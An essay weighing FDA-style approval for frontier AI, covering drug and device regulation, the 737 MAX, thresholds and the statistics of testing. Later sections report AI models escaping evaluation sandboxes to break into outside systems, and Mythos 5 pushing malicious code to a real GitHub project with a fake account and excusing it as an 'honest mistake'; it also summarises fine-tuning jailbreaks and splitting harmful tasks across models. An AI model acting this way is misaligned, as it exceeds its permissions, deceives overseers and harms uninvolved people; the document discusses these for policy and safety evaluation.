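A stand-in measure can badly mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable assumption that this would prevent deaths. Instead, the drugs probably killed about 50,000 Americans a year, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. An early trial had recorded nine deaths among patients on one such drug and one among those on a placebo, but nobody published the results.

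The most disputed recent case is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company stopped two large trials in 2019 because the drug seemed unlikely to help. After analysing fuller data, it reported that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not the other. The FDA's outside advisers were unconvinced, but the agency approved the drug in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, mostly without symptoms. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug.

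Three of the advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay only for patients in approved studies. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 without finishing the trial that was meant to show whether it worked, so nobody can be certain that the approval was wrong. Lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, which suggests that clearing amyloid has some value as a stand-in for benefit to patients, but does not prove that Biogen's drug works.

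Accelerated approval makes sense only if companies finish the later studies. Five years after the 2008 approvals, Moore and Furberg found 59 studies still unfulfilled, of which companies had submitted only 8 for FDA review. The researchers also found that drugs given faster reviews were tested in fewer patients and still had unanswered safety questions (Healio, *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study*, 2013). More than seven in ten of the follow-up commitments and reports for drugs approved from 2013 to 2016 were late by the end of 2020, according to research cited in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024).

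Newer evidence is more encouraging. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, reported that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. Because this is a share of drugs rather than studies, it is not directly comparable with the older figures. If companies do usually finish, the main harm is that patients spend time taking a drug before anyone knows whether it helps.

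### Industry influence

The companies that the FDA regulates pay for much of its work. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites an estimate that user fees fund 65 percent of it. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. Staff also move between the agency and the industry. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner.

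These arrangements give companies influence, but it is hard to show that this influence changed particular decisions. Carpenter told Conversations with Tyler that proof would require knowing what an independent agency would have done in the same case. Even a neutral regulator might decide faster on large, established firms because it is less uncertain about them. He also pointed out in Pharmaceutical Executive that the industry had strongly opposed many of the FDA's powers as they grew. The fees also paid for faster reviews and more thorough factory inspections, as the agency's staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019.

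Drug companies can also put pressure on the FDA through patient groups, which they help to fund and which have become skilled at demanding approvals. In 2016 a senior FDA official overruled her staff to approve eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, on limited evidence that it worked. Many insurers then refused to pay for it. Their refusal limited the damage if the approval was a mistake, but it also meant that FDA approval no longer decided whether patients could get the drug.

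Europe's drug approval standards rose towards America's. If industry pressure always weakened regulators, America's should have fallen towards Europe's instead. Carpenter and Ezell describe the earlier European system as one that accepted cheaper trials, and summaries in place of full data. The change is good evidence that competition between countries does not have to produce ever weaker rules. It is much weaker evidence that regulators are independent, because large firms can benefit from expensive rules that keep smaller rivals out.

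### Would an FDA for AI cost lives?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* applies the lesson of beta blockers to AI, arguing that holding a model back would lead to deaths because AI can find new drugs, protect hospitals from hackers and help doctors read scans. The harm could be greater than from delaying any single medicine, because the same model has uses throughout the economy. The essay also says that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas many AI models remain in use for only 10 to 15 months.

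The comparison of times exaggerates the problem, since the 10 to 15 years include discovering the drug and running all its trials. The FDA's target for reviewing most new drugs has been about ten months. Even that would take up most of the useful life of many models, so an AI regulator would have to work much faster than the FDA or accept very large losses.

Governments can also delay AI without a formal approval system. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" for AI, but he argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the government's informal vetting might be worse. Export controls had forced the AI company Anthropic to shut down its Claude Fable model for weeks, and companies had no public standard for what would make a model safe enough. A formal agency would at least have to explain its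 decisions and allow appeals.

The main reply to the argument about lost lives is that AI models could harm people who never use them, whereas a drug's side effects mostly affect the patient who takes it and stands to gain from it. Carpenter and Ezell describe the risk from AI models as potentially "highly diffusive and contagious". For instance, a model that helped someone make a virus could harm people in countries that had never approved it. Withdrawing the model would not stop the virus, whereas Vioxx stopped causing most of its harm once patients stopped taking it.

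This reply works only for some AI risks. If a model gives a user bad tax advice, the damage is limited and mostly reversible, and a long delay to prevent it would be hard to justify.

### When a delay is worth having

Delaying a model's release is worthwhile when the expected harm averted exceeds the benefit lost. Counting only lives, this means *p* × *r* × *H* > *B*, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe if a company releases the model now, *r* is the share of that risk the delay would remove, *H* is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and *B* is the number who would die because the model's benefits came later.

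Take some invented figures. A six-month delay costs 5,000 lives, mainly because medical advances arrive later. It gives researchers time to remove half the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. The answer then depends on how likely the catastrophe was:

| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Expected deaths averted | Deaths caused by the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
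| 1 in 100 | 50,000 | 5,000 | Delay |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | No difference |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 | Release |

If the worst outcome were 50,000 deaths, close to Graham's highest estimate for Vioxx, the same delay would be worthwhile only with a chance of disaster above 20 percent. So a person can consistently think the FDA is too slow with drugs and still want a long delay for an AI model.

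The share of risk removed matters just as much. If six months of work removed only 5 percent of the risk, the chance of the 10-million-death catastrophe would have to be above 1 in 100 to justify the delay. A fixed waiting period, as some have proposed for AI, achieves little if nobody uses the time to test or repair the model.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to base it on. Carpenter warns against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst possible. Imagining ever larger disasters is the opposite danger. If the catastrophe in the example killed all 8 billion people alive, a chance of about 1 in 800,000 would justify the delay, and nobody can measure a probability that small. Carpenter and Ezell therefore say that a regulator should not impose the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. It should also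 consider how people would respond to the danger, and a model that finds security flaws before attackers do might be part of that response.

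## What exactly would be approved when the product is software

An approved drug is the same substance in every pharmacy, and it stays the same for decades. Its manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for a major change to how it makes the drug, notifies the agency of a moderate one, and lists minor ones in a yearly report. A frontier model, by contrast, reaches users as a set of weights combined with the developer's written instructions, filters that block some requests, and tools such as a web browser. The developer can change any of these at any time, and its customers can change some of them.

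A workable approval for an AI product would probably cover one configuration and a stated range of changes to it. Anyone who wanted to make a change outside that range would have to apply again, because the change would create a risk that the original tests did not cover. If the regulator approved only the weights, it would miss many important changes, but if it approved the whole assembled product, it would receive a new application whenever a customer rewrote a sentence of instructions.

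### Changes after testing

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards, though less.

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This spares small firms, but fine-tuning on Qi's ten examples would also fall far below the threshold. An approval rule should instead depend on what the fine-tuning does. A law firm that trains a model on its own contracts should not need a new approval if the safeguards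 still pass the original tests. Someone who trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests should have to apply as the maker of a new product. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service could be required, as a condition of its own approval, to retest each customer's version.

Adding tools or instructions to a model can change its risk as much as changing its weights. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". In a plain chat window, the same weights could describe an attack but not carry it out. The business that connects a model to a payment system or a factory is often not the developer, so that business should apply for approval. The developer's approval could list the kinds of tool the developer had tested, and a business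 would need to apply only to use other kinds.

The developer is the obvious applicant for an update, but it is harder to say which updates are large enough to need approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Nobody would have called the update a new model, and the company's tests before release had looked good. A regulator could let developers make small updates after rerunning a fixed set of tests, and require a new application if the results changed by more than a set amount. That rule would probably have missed the GPT-4o problem, so the developer would also have to monitor the model in use and be able to reverse an update quickly.

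An update also affects every company that has built a product on the model, and these companies may not know that anything has changed. The consultancy Innolitics, which helps firms get medical software through the FDA, recounts in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that it has suggested these companies rerun their tests every night to catch such changes.

Combining systems can create a risk that neither has alone. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) how an attacker can split a harmful task between two models. A capable model with good safeguards does the difficult parts, which look innocent on their own, and a weaker model without safeguards does the rest. Drug regulators partly address this sort of problem by requiring a company that combines two approved drugs in one pill to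 get approval for the pill. A firm that sells a product made of several models could likewise apply for approval of the combination. Attackers who combine models themselves would not seek approval, so the evaluators of each model would have to consider what it adds to the others already available.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case for requiring a new approval, even if the developer already has permission to offer the model through its own service. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor the model or withdraw it. The developer should apply before publishing. A later approval would not help, because the people who download and alter the model may be anonymous or abroad. Evaluators should remove the safeguards themselves before testing the model.

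### When a developer would need permission

A regulator could require approval at any of four points. Choosing a later one gives it more evidence but leaves more time for something to go wrong before approval.

| Approval required | What the regulator could examine | What it would come too late for, or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Plans, security and forecasts of the model's abilities | Unexpected abilities, since no model exists yet |
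| Before internal use | The trained model in isolation | Theft or escape during training and testing |
| Before release | The model, its safeguards and the record of internal use | Harm from internal use |
| Before each high-risk use | A finished product doing a particular job | Harm from general use that nobody submitted for approval |

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for approval regulation of frontier models, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. Before training, a developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power must describe the model and its timetable, forecast how its abilities will grow and show that agreed security measures are in place. The regulator then authorises the training and monitors it. During training, the regulator lists the conditions for release, and the developer plans experiments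 to show that the model meets each one. If the results satisfy the regulator, it issues a "deployment card" that sets out how the developer may release the model and which safeguards it must maintain.

The main reason to require approval before training is that someone could steal the weights long before release. *Certified Safe* also puts the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over $100 million, and a developer that has already spent that much will push much harder for approval than one that has only made plans. But the regulator has to rule on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. The plan itself describes abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow, so such forecasts can't be trusted very far. Permission to train should therefore depend mostly on security and containment, which inspectors can check in advance.

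The first of five major difficulties listed in the plan is that developers might use a model without permission, for instance inside the company. OpenAI has made internal use a separate step. Under the rules it set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the rules in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

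OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment during research. Once staff start using it for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. Before that step, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. Before release, it runs more evaluations and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. OpenAI judges its own work, so this is still not approval regulation. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

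In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before any of these reviews would have applied. The models were in an internal cybersecurity evaluation and got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have covered it. A review before staff use would not have stopped it either, because it was still being tested. Only conditions on training and testing could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has since moved in this direction, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

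Internal use can also produce evidence that a regulator needs. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes how limited staff use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that its earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. If a regulator had banned all internal use before full approval, nobody would have found those failures until later, possibly after release. Drug law deals with a similar problem through the IND, which lets a company begin small trials after a 30-day review. An AI regulator could similarly let a limited number of staff use a new model under close monitoring.

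Approving each high-risk use separately is closest to what the FDA does now, and it gives the regulator a specific use to test. But it works only if someone presents the product for that use. The trade publication MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models (the kind behind ChatGPT) had used one for their mental health. General chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, even though some falsely claim to be therapists.

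A regulator would therefore need to review the most capable models at three stages, with a security check before training, a quick permit for limited internal use and a full review before release. If each review took two months and none overlapped with other work, they would delay release by half a year, a large part of a model's useful life. But the first review could take place while the developer prepares its data, and much of the last could rely on results from internal use.

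### Computing power or capability

A rule of this kind has to state which models it covers. Laws so far have mostly used the amount of computing that goes into training. President Biden's 2023 order set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A developer can estimate the figure before it starts, because training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

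computing used ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European threshold and just below the American one. A developer could stay under a limit by using slightly less data, with little effect on what the model can do.

The computing used to train a model is easy to measure, but it is only a rough proxy for danger and becomes less reliable each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later with about an eighth as many. A fixed threshold would miss these newer models, but repeatedly lowering it would catch more and more harmless ones. A training threshold also doesn't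 account for tools, or for the extra computing a model may use to work through a problem after release.

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. OpenAI uses both computing and capability thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the computing thresholds in law, while its *Preparedness Framework* defines levels of ability that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI tests for these levels during development and before release. In August 2026, it warned that Astra might reach the *Preparedness Framework*'s "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After further evaluations, OpenAI decided in September that Astra had reached that level, the first model it had placed there.

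If approval depends only on a model's capabilities, a developer cannot know before training whether it needs permission to train, because those capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. A careless developer may not look hard enough to find a dangerous ability. Someone also has to decide which abilities count and whether the tests can detect them.

The two kinds of threshold work better together. The regulator can use expected computing to decide which developers must notify it and run the tests, and use the results to decide which models need full approval. It would also need power to call in a model that used little computing but did unusually well. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an OpenAI proposal would add a third measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Developers would use it alongside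 other tests. Perplexity follows general ability more closely than computing does, but it would not by itself distinguish a model good at poetry from one good at designing viruses.

### How the FDA handles medical software

The FDA has regulated software as a medical device for decades. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple products such as elastic bandages, and most devices in this class need no review before sale. Class III includes pacemakers and other devices whose failure could kill, and their makers generally have to submit clinical evidence, much as drug companies do. Most medical AI is in class II. Its makers usually file a submission called a 510(k) to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

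The 510(k) route is fairly quick because the FDA only compares the device with an earlier one. But small differences can add up over a chain of comparisons. If each version of a product were allowed to make 10 percent more errors than the last, the tenth successor could make about 2.6 times as many as the original. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) process could not generally establish that a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it. Developers of frontier models would find such a route attractive, since each new model could be compared with the last one, but the abilities of these models change much more between versions than those of a typical class II device.

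Once a device is on sale, its maker decides whether a software change needs a new 510(k). The maker must file one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and otherwise records its reasons for not filing. Leaving this decision to the maker is reasonable when engineers can trace what a change will do, but riskier when they have retrained a model and can only observe the results.

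In 2017 the FDA tried to assess the company instead of the product. Nine firms, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, joined a pilot called Pre-Cert, in which the agency examined how they designed, tested and monitored software. The plan was to let a firm with good practices sell lower-risk software after a shorter review or none at all. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022, concluding that the approach was not practical without new legislation. During the pilot, it still had to review each product through the usual routes, could not compel the volunteer firms to supply data, and had few products to study. The pilot therefore left open whether a well-run company reliably makes safe software.

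Advance approval of planned changes has lasted better. A maker submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The first plans appeared by 2020, before Congress had authorised them, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan for software that looks for tumours in chest scans, for example, might allow the company to retrain it on images from a new scanner as long as accuracy stayed above a set level. This works because the company knows what it is trying to improve. A frontier developer could plan some updates this way, such as a fix for a known security weakness, but it could not list the new abilities its next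 round of training might produce.

### Assessing AI somewhat like a doctor

Generative AI, which produces text or images, fits these rules badly because nobody can test every question a patient might type. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, takes the training and licensing of doctors as a model. Doctors take exams, work under supervision and face further checks during their careers, but medical schools do not test them on every case they might meet.

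The proposed assessment begins with standard tests of the finished device. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, such as clinical knowledge and whether the AI recognises emergencies and indicates uncertainty. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the AI alongside doctors without showing them its answers, using actors as patients or, for riskier products, carrying out a clinical study. How much evidence the FDA would want depends on how independently the AI acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. An AI that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor's involvement would count as less risky than one that starts emergency treatment for a stroke.

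The FDA would assess "the final user-facing device", not the general-purpose model underneath it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about the model, which device makers could then cite in their applications. This is a sensible division of work for medicine, but the device maker remains responsible for a product whose main component belongs to someone else. The agency also asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes to that component, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

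The comparison with doctors has limits. Medical exams work partly because a person who can answer hard questions can usually be trusted with easy ones, but AI models sometimes get easy questions wrong even when they can answer hard ones. Every copy of a model may also make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Adrienne Lenz, a regulatory specialist at a law firm, is sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) because the FDA's device centre has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Follow-up studies of approved drugs have also been slow, which is another reason for doubt, although software is much easier to monitor because a company can rerun thousands of tests overnight.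 The FDA's paper changes nothing for now, as the agency took comments until October 19, 2026, and left open whether it would need new powers.

Even the number of generative devices that the FDA has authorised depends on how one defines the product. By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and the health department told MedTech Dive that none of them was generative. But Innolitics says that the FDA cleared a device with a language model, made by UpDoc, in December 2025. By Innolitics's description, the model handles the conversation while a fixed set of rules makes the medical decisions, which may explain the disagreement. This design is also useful for a regulator, because the rules are the part that can do harm and they do not vary.

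### AI prescribers in Utah

Utah has gone further than the FDA by letting AI prescribe some medicines in small trials. In the first trial, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acts alone, and about 10 percent afterwards, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper oversight by a doctor put patients at risk.

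A second pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, covers new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe topical acne medicines from a short list, and that doctors' oversight loosens in stages. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision after the AI makes it, and after that doctors check only a weekly sample.

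This is approval in stages, and its strength depends on the sample size. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients, but only an 8 percent chance of seeing none among the first 500. If it made one with a patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none among 500 would again be about 61 percent. Five hundred patients are probably enough for acne cream but far too few for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose. These figures also hold only if later patients get the same AI as the first 500, so the count should start again after a substantial update.

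### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-known example of a regulator that approved software without understanding how it had changed. The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward, which affected how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated by adding software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres and only when two kinds of reading triggered it. It could move the tail surface by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed one of the two triggers, so a single faulty sensor could set the system off. It could then act repeatedly as the pilots tried to correct it.

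The FAA allows manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and it had delegated much of the work on the MAX to Boeing. In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An FAA spokesman told the New York Times in 2019 that the change had not triggered a new safety assessment because it did not affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruising.

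A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS. *Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA as a model by citing the agency's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024. That count excludes both crashes because they involved foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. The record is still excellent, but it depends on the regulator learning of important changes, which did not happen in this case.

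An AI regulator would also have to delegate, since developers know their models best and employ most of the people able to test them. The MAX case suggests two limits on that delegation. Whether a change needs a new assessment should depend on the worst the changed system could do if it failed, because by that measure the expanded MCAS was a different product. The company should also have to report the change to the people who made the original decision, not just to someone at the agency. In 2020, Congress required aircraft makers to disclose systems that can operate critical controls without a command from the crew. An equivalent rule would require AI developers to report whenever they let a model take a new kind of action without a person's approval.

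## Whether tests can supply the evidence an approval needs

A regulator that hears about every change to a product still has to judge whether the product is safe enough. The FDA can usually do this because clinical trials give it numbers to act on. AI developers also run many tests, but these rarely show how often a model will cause harm in real use, which a regulator needs to know before approving it.

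### Why a drug trial supports a decision

Suppose a computer randomly assigns half of the 6,000 patients in a trial to a new drug and the other half to a placebo. Because the assignment is random, the two groups will be similar in age, diet, general health and even traits nobody thought to measure. If 60 people on the drug develop liver damage and only 30 on the placebo do, the drug is the likely cause, since chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 500 trials.

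This works because the doctors knew to check the liver, the patients were comparable and had taken the same substance, and enough of them fell ill that the difference was unlikely to be chance. Six cases against three would have been weak evidence. Carpenter and Ezell add that researchers know the consequences of such damage, including how likely a patient is to need a transplant, so the FDA can weigh the harm against the drug's benefits.

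AI developers can easily copy the random assignment used in drug trials by giving a new model to a random half of their users and comparing how often each half complains. For harms that are common and easy to see, such as wrong answers about tax, this kind of trial could be about as good as a drug trial and much cheaper. But the harms that lead people to ask for an FDA for AI are mostly rare or hard to see, and some have never happened.

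### Harms nobody has counted

No AI model has caused a pandemic or a nationwide blackout, so evaluators have no past cases to learn from. They have to imagine how a model might cause one and then test for the steps. In red-teaming, a common method, testers play the attacker and try to provoke harmful behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators run on banks, which are biased towards disasters that people have already thought of. Regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a large enough fall in house prices.

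Even when testers can name a harm, they may have no way to say how likely it is. The economist Frank Knight described this kind of uncertainty in 1921, and Carpenter and Ezell say nobody knows whether regulators can escape it with AI. Suppose testers find that a model gives correct help with one difficult step in making a virus. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, a regulator would also need to know how many people want to make one, how many would use this model, and how many would fail at some other step. The test measures only how well the model helps with the one step. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting a fixed limit on what models can do, but it would have to choose that limit by judgement.

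A model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request, the length of a conversation or the tools it has, whereas a drug acts on the liver in much the same way in a hospital as at home. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 after it had attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated replays, the model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. A regulator that relied on questioning the model would have reached the wrong conclusion about its behaviour.

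Some users also work hard to find a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, whereas patients don't try to make their medicine harm them. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, an ordinary user will probably never see it happen. An attacker whose software makes 300,000 different attempts has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and can then post the method for others to use. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model resisted jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in both its own tests and outside tests. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure how long the safeguards hold against a determined attacker, and an approval would need that figure.

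### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see none, they can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. When *p* is small, that value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

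| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day this would allow at 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but the test cannot show it. A drug trial of 3,000 people has the same weakness, but a model reaches more people than a drug does, and reaches them sooner. A thousand failures a day would be tolerable if each were a bad recipe, but not if each helped someone attack a hospital's computers.

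Testers can sometimes get enough trials easily, because running 3 million short questions through a model is fairly cheap. Making the trials independent is harder, and they seldom are. Testers who write 30 situations and reword each one 100 times have 3,000 trials, but if rewording a situation never changes whether the model fails, they have only 30 results. If the model passes all 30, the testers can conclude only that it probably fails in fewer than one situation in ten.

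Real failures do come in clusters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Thousands of correctly configured tests without an incident would have provided almost no evidence about this failure.

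It is also hard to say how often such a failure happens. Anthropic found the first three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts, or records of model runs, in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds turned up four, or one in 120 million. The failure rate depends on which runs count as chances to fail, so neither figure is definitive. A drug trial avoids this problem because every patient who takes the drug counts.

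### What the best current tests have found

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability so far. The test is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a model can practise attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers planted no way into this one. They also turned off the models' cyber safeguards.

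| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Until April, no model had finished an easier range, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

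GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all twelve attempts, which is enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that it would succeed at least 78 percent of the time. A small test can therefore show that a dangerous ability exists, but showing that one is almost absent takes far more runs. At $168 a run, the 3,000 failed attempts needed to show that a model's success rate is below 1 in 1,000 would cost about $500,000, and the 3 million needed for 1 in a million would cost about $500 million.

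The result is weaker evidence of what the models could do against real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had already acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds under these conditions may still be caught by a company's security team.

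Tests of the same model can also give quite different impressions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on attacks against real software and hardware, sorted by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of easy tasks, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones, up from 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the tasks in the most difficult group, though it had broken into Zero Energy in every run it completed. Both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the evaluator's labels are a poor guide to how difficult a task will be for a model.

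An approval agency would have to replace its tests often, because once every new model passes a test, the results can no longer be used to tell which models are more dangerous. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the Zero Energy test to last much longer.

The July 2026 test, in which Mythos 5 attacked the software project, was also meant to measure hacking ability. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on tasks that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It left internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off to measure the most the models could do. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, across 10 runs, and that they were more severe than it had expected.

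XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst case. Mythos 5 first tried and failed to solve its task by permitted means. It concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and used a fake account to press for approval. When a reviewer found problems, it called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

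Some of the tasks had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended approach. This may explain part of the models' behaviour, but not all of it, because in some runs they exceeded their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. A model with nine clean runs could still misbehave up to 28 percent of the time, so the test was far too small to clear the other models, though it was large enough to expose Mythos 5.

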